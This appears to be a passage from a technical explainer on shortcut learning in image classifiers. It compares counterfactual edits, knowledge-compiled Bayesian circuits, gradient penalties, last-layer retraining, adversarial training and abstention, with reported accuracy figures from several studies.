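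Counterfactual knowledge distillation trains an image generator on the same pictures. The generator alters each picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a judge then checks whether the red square has really changed class. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. After one round and some retraining of the output layer, average accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent and worst-group accuracy to 88.3 per cent.

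Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance, because the generator finds changes that the classifier responds to, but the judge has to know the concept. In the experiment, the judge was another network, trained on balanced pictures, that stood in for a human expert. A person would have had to check about 4,000 altered pictures, four for each of the 1,000 originals.

Edits can also do harm if they change more than intended. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, pasted photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water and added a watermark to some of them. Both the background and the watermark were shortcuts. Training with replaced backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4 per cent, but this fell to 63.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other class without changing the label. Networks tolerated more bad edits if the edits also covered the watermark.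 In a linear classifier trained on noiseless data, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

### A model of how the picture arises

Darwiche (2020), in *An Advance on Variable Elimination with Applications to Tensor-Based Computation*, built knowledge of rectangles into the classifier itself. The task was to tell tall rectangles from wide ones in noisy pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. He started with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with tables of probabilities for how each depends on others. In this one, a picture begins with an upper left corner, a height and a width. These determine which rows and columns the rectangle covers. For example, it covers row i exactly when

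top ≤ i < top + height.

A pixel belongs to the rectangle if the rectangle covers both its row and column. Noise then turns on some background pixels.

To classify a picture, the model in effect considers every rectangle that could have produced it:

P(tall | picture) ∝ Σ P(rectangle) · P(picture | rectangle), with the sum over all tall rectangles.

There are 55 possible runs of rows and 55 possible runs of columns, so there are at most 3,025 rectangles to consider. Darwiche compiled the Bayesian network into a circuit of arithmetic operations. Gradient descent can adjust the numbers in this circuit as it adjusts the weights of a neural network.

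He compared two such circuits, one with the exact rules for rows, columns and labels fixed in advance and one that had to learn them from examples. The accuracies are averages over 25 runs.

| Training examples | Rules fixed | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82.64% | 53.29% |
| 100 | 96.08% | 62.20% |
| 500 | 99.51% | 84.94% |
| 1,000 | 98.39% | 88.69% |
| Adjustable parameters | 136 | 4,428 |

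The rules for rows and columns account for most of the difference in parameters. Each of the 20 rows and columns needs a table with 10 positions, 10 sizes and two possible answers, which makes 4,000 numbers in all. With fixed rules, the score drops when the number of examples rises from 500 to 1,000, which may be due to a single failed run. One run at about 64 per cent and 24 almost perfect runs would give both the reported average and the reported standard deviation of 7 points.

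Darwiche also built a model of digits made of seven segments, like those on a pocket calculator. After training on 1,000 examples, the circuit with fixed rules was right 98.44 per cent of the time, while the other circuit was right 35.67 per cent of the time.

Neither circuit is an ordinary neural network. Even the one that learned its rules was given the dependencies between variables, so the experiment measures the value of exact rules and doesn't compare this approach with deep learning. It also doesn't test for missing properties, since every picture shows a rectangle.

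Fixed rules prevent many shortcuts, because a feature outside the model can't affect the answer. If all the rectangles near the top of the training pictures were tall, the circuit could still learn that tall ones are more likely there. But this would change only its starting probabilities, which a clear picture would normally outweigh.

Someone has to know the whole concept to write such a model. People can do this for rectangles and calculator digits but rarely for photographs, because nobody can write down how a few variables determine the pixels in a picture of a horse.

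### Penalties on irrelevant regions

It is often easier to say what a classifier should ignore than to define the concept. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark irrelevant parts of the training inputs. They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

λ Σ Aₙd (∂/∂xₙd Σ log pₙₖ)², with the inner sum over the classes k.

Here xₙd is pixel d of example n, and pₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k. Aₙd is 1 if someone has marked the pixel and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly a tiny change to the pixel would affect the output, so the penalty discourages the network from reacting to marked pixels. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

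Researchers tested this on MNIST digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. Ordinary training gave 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 96 per cent for the same kind of network on normal MNIST. When they marked the patches, accuracy returned to normal.

A smaller experiment shows that penalising the use of one feature can make a network learn another. Each picture was a 5 by 5 grid of coloured pixels, and two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks consistently learned the rule about the corners. When training penalised the use of the corners, they learned the rule about the top row instead.

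Ross and colleagues used this effect to search for alternative classifiers when nobody knows which pixels to mark. They train a classifier, automatically mark the pixels with the largest derivatives, and train another classifier with a penalty on its derivatives at those pixels. An expert can then choose among the resulting classifiers. On the digits with patches, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy. On the coloured pictures, the third classifier did no better than guessing, because the first two had learned the only two rules and the pixels for both were now penalised.

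Marking takes work, but not every picture needs it. For the coloured pictures, marking about 1,000 examples (5 per cent of the data) was enough, or only 50 if every batch of training examples included some marked ones. Choosing λ is also hard, because a weak penalty will tend to score best on a validation set with the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues therefore suggest making the penalty about as large as the ordinary loss. Even a derivative of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores a pixel, since a larger change to that pixel might still affect the answer.

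Marks also can't express every kind of knowledge. We could mark the background of a rectangle as irrelevant, but C, F and R all depend on the same pixels of the outline, so no choice of marks would specify that a network should check whether the outline is closed.

### Retraining the output layer

If a network already computes the right features but gives them too little weight, it may be enough to change the weights in the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their method deep feature reweighting. It has three steps:

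- train the whole network in the ordinary way;
- discard the output layer and keep the other layers fixed;
- train a new output layer on a small, balanced set in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common.

The earlier linear classifier shows why balance helps. Suppose the balanced set contains (3, 1) and (−3, 1) with the label +1, and (3, −1) and (−3, −1) with the label −1. The strong feature now doesn't help predict the label, so its best weight is zero, and the new classifier relies entirely on the weak feature.

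On Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds against land or water, this retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. Some loss is expected, because the background does help classify typical pictures. On the task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. The retraining takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million restyled ImageNet photographs.

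Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that networks can learn what the birds look like even when they seem to rely on the background. They trained one network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test pictures but 94 per cent when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

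Alavi instead trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts. The networks scored 99.2 per cent on ordinary test pictures and zero on the worst group. Retraining only the output layer on edited pictures raised the worst-group score to just 19.0 per cent, because the earlier layers had never learned to recognise the animals. Training the whole network on the edited pictures raised it to 71.3 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with texture. Retraining the output layer on restyled photographs raised a ResNet-50's shape score from 21 to 34 per cent, but training the whole network on them gave 81 per cent.

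In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) suggests why it doesn't always work. Early layers tended to pick up the shortcut and later layers tended to lose the intended feature, but neither effect was confined to a single layer. The best layers to retrain therefore depend on the network and the data.

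To assemble a balanced set, someone has to know the shortcut and label the pictures for it. Balancing one shortcut also leaves any others as predictive as before. In our rectangle example, balancing closed and open outlines would require outlines with gaps, so the developer would need near misses anyway.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the most harmful permitted change to each training example and trains the network to give the right answer despite it. In symbols, it seeks the weights w that minimise

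E[max L(w, x + δ, y)], with the maximum over all changes δ no larger than ε.

L is the loss, and y is the original label. The maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so in practice a short gradient search looks for a δ that makes the loss high before each weight update. A ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation.

In the linear example, the logit for the correct class was 3w₁ + w₂. If an attacker can change each feature by ε, and both weights are positive, the logit falls to

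(3 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂.

When ε is 0.5, the first weight grows five times as fast as the second, compared with three times in ordinary training. When ε is 1.5, any positive weight on the second feature raises the loss, so training removes that feature. This helps if the second feature is a fragile pattern, but not if it is the property that defines the concept.

This fits the results in the previous section, where training against small changes made digit classifiers worse at detecting changes to the digit itself.

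To use adversarial training, a developer needs to know how much an image can change without affecting its correct label, but doesn't need to name any shortcut. For a rectangle drawn with lines one pixel wide, this limit is very low, because erasing a single pixel opens a gap. Training that allowed this change would label outlines with gaps as rectangles, which would teach the network the opposite of what a near miss teaches.

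### When removing one shortcut exposes another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that methods for reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. Part of their evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object in the picture are shortcuts for identifying the type of car. They say earlier work assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut.

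Alavi explains how this can happen in a linear classifier, where each feature adds to or subtracts from a total. Suppose the bird adds or subtracts 2, the background 3 and the watermark 4. If only the watermark points to the wrong answer, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. If a developer removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and the classifier is wrong because the background no longer compensates for the watermark.

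In the worst case, when both shortcuts mislead, the total still rises from −5 to −2 after the developer removes the background, and to 2 after the developer also removes the watermark. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, although accuracy on particular groups can fall.

Networks trained on the pictures of birds with watermarks behaved as predicted. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5 per cent with neither covered, 93.4 per cent with only the background covered, 85.8 per cent with only the watermark covered, and 98.2 per cent with both covered.

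The effect was much larger in a test with cats and dogs. Alavi planted eight shortcuts and covered four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four misled the classifier. A developer who tested only the four covered shortcuts would have missed this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same criticism of the usual tests, which show that a network avoids known shortcuts but not that it uses relevant features.

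A developer doesn't always have to remove every shortcut. In Alavi's linear model, the intended feature only has to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined. If the bird contributed 5 in our example, removing the watermark alone would be enough, because the remaining shortcuts add up to only 3. But the intended feature must have some weight, and C has none on rectangles and triangles.

### How the methods compare

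Two studies from 2026 compared these methods and got quite different results. Alavi measured worst-group accuracy on three standard datasets. Group DRO, which both studies included, gives extra weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
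| Output-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Automatically generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits are possible on the first two datasets because their creators assembled the pictures from separate parts. A developer would have to generate the edits for real photographs, and generated edits worked less well. Only 14 to 43 per cent of those that passed the automatic check changed the type of background. Generated edits gave no improvement on hair colour.

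Delzer and Bender deliberately used much less data. Most of their datasets had 800 training pictures, with eight in each of the smallest groups. Their table gives the average accuracy over the four groups. The penalty, which is related to Ross and colleagues' earlier method, discourages sensitivity to the shortcut inside the network.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Output-layer retraining | Group DRO | Penalty | Counterfactual examples |
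|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Breast cancer, two rare groups | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Breast cancer, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Output-layer retraining did well in Alavi's comparison but poorly on most of these datasets, probably because it had so few balanced examples there. On the follicle dataset, where it had 93 per group, it nearly matched the best method. Delzer and Bender also retrained on pictures from the original training set, which they say probably weakened the method.

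The success of counterfactual examples needs qualification, because Bender helped to develop the method and its judge had learned from balanced data. The other methods also had outside help, in the form of correct labels for the shortcut. When the researchers tried to get those labels by grouping heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, the labels were good enough in only five of nine cases. Choosing the best settings was also difficult, because most validation sets contained only two pictures from each of the smallest groups.

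In all of these datasets, the intended feature already separated the classes. The figures therefore measure how well the methods shift a network from a shortcut to a feature it could have learned from the original data. They are weak evidence about whether the methods can teach properties that weren't needed to classify that data.

### Letting the classifier decline

Shi and colleagues' digit network had to classify every possible picture as a 0 or a 1, including static and an entirely white square. A third output for "neither" or a rule for withholding an answer would remove this problem.

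A simple rule for when to decline to answer uses the classifier's confidence. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. If the classifier gives its preferred class a probability of p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should decline when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it declines when its confidence is below 90 per cent.

Withholding low-confidence answers works only if the confidence is accurate for unusual inputs. In the linear example, suppose the weak feature defines the concept. The classifier is 99.97 per cent confident in its wrong answer on (3, −1) but only 73 per cent confident in its right answer on (0, 1). With a threshold of 90 per cent, it would give the wrong answer and withhold the right one. Many of the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues would also pass this threshold, since networks classified them with over 99 per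 cent confidence.

A classifier could also decline to label any input that is too far from every training example. This would exclude static and the white square, and nobody would need to know the properties of a digit. It would do little about a handwritten 1 with three white specks, which the digit network classifies as a 0. The specks change at most three of 256 pixels, and two people's 1s usually differ by more than that, so a detector that accepts normal variation in handwriting would accept the specks too. Near misses are difficult for the same reason. A rectangle with a small gap is closer to some training examples than most complete rectangles are.

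What a network learns from a "neither" class depends on which examples the developer collects for it. If they were all images of static, the network could recognise the class by its scattered pixels and still accept an L-shape as a rectangle. Nguyen and colleagues' extra class for fooling images had a similar weakness, since the ImageNet network apparently learned to detect the style of those images.

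A developer can also train several classifiers and decline to classify a shape when they disagree. Suppose one has learned "R" and another "F". They disagree on the L-shape, the leaning parallelogram and the square spiral, so all three would be declined. Both accept the four-sided outline with a gap, because neither checks C. Disagreement can still help a developer find examples that need attention. Alavi used disagreement between two networks, together with low confidence, to pick out troublesome pictures without any labels. In all nine runs on datasets with exact edits, this led to the same edits as a search that used the labels.

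A model of how the pictures arise can decline more selectively. A model like Darwiche's can calculate how probable a picture is under its rules, so it could decline static, which would require far more noise than the training pictures contained. But it would accept a filled L-shape, made by cutting a 2 by 2 corner from a 6 by 6 square, as a rectangle. Under its rules, the L-shape could be a rectangle of 6 by 4 pixels with eight pixels of noise beside it, and the training pictures had up to ten noisy pixels. The model treats each noisy pixel separately, so a solid block of eight is as probable as eight scattered specks.
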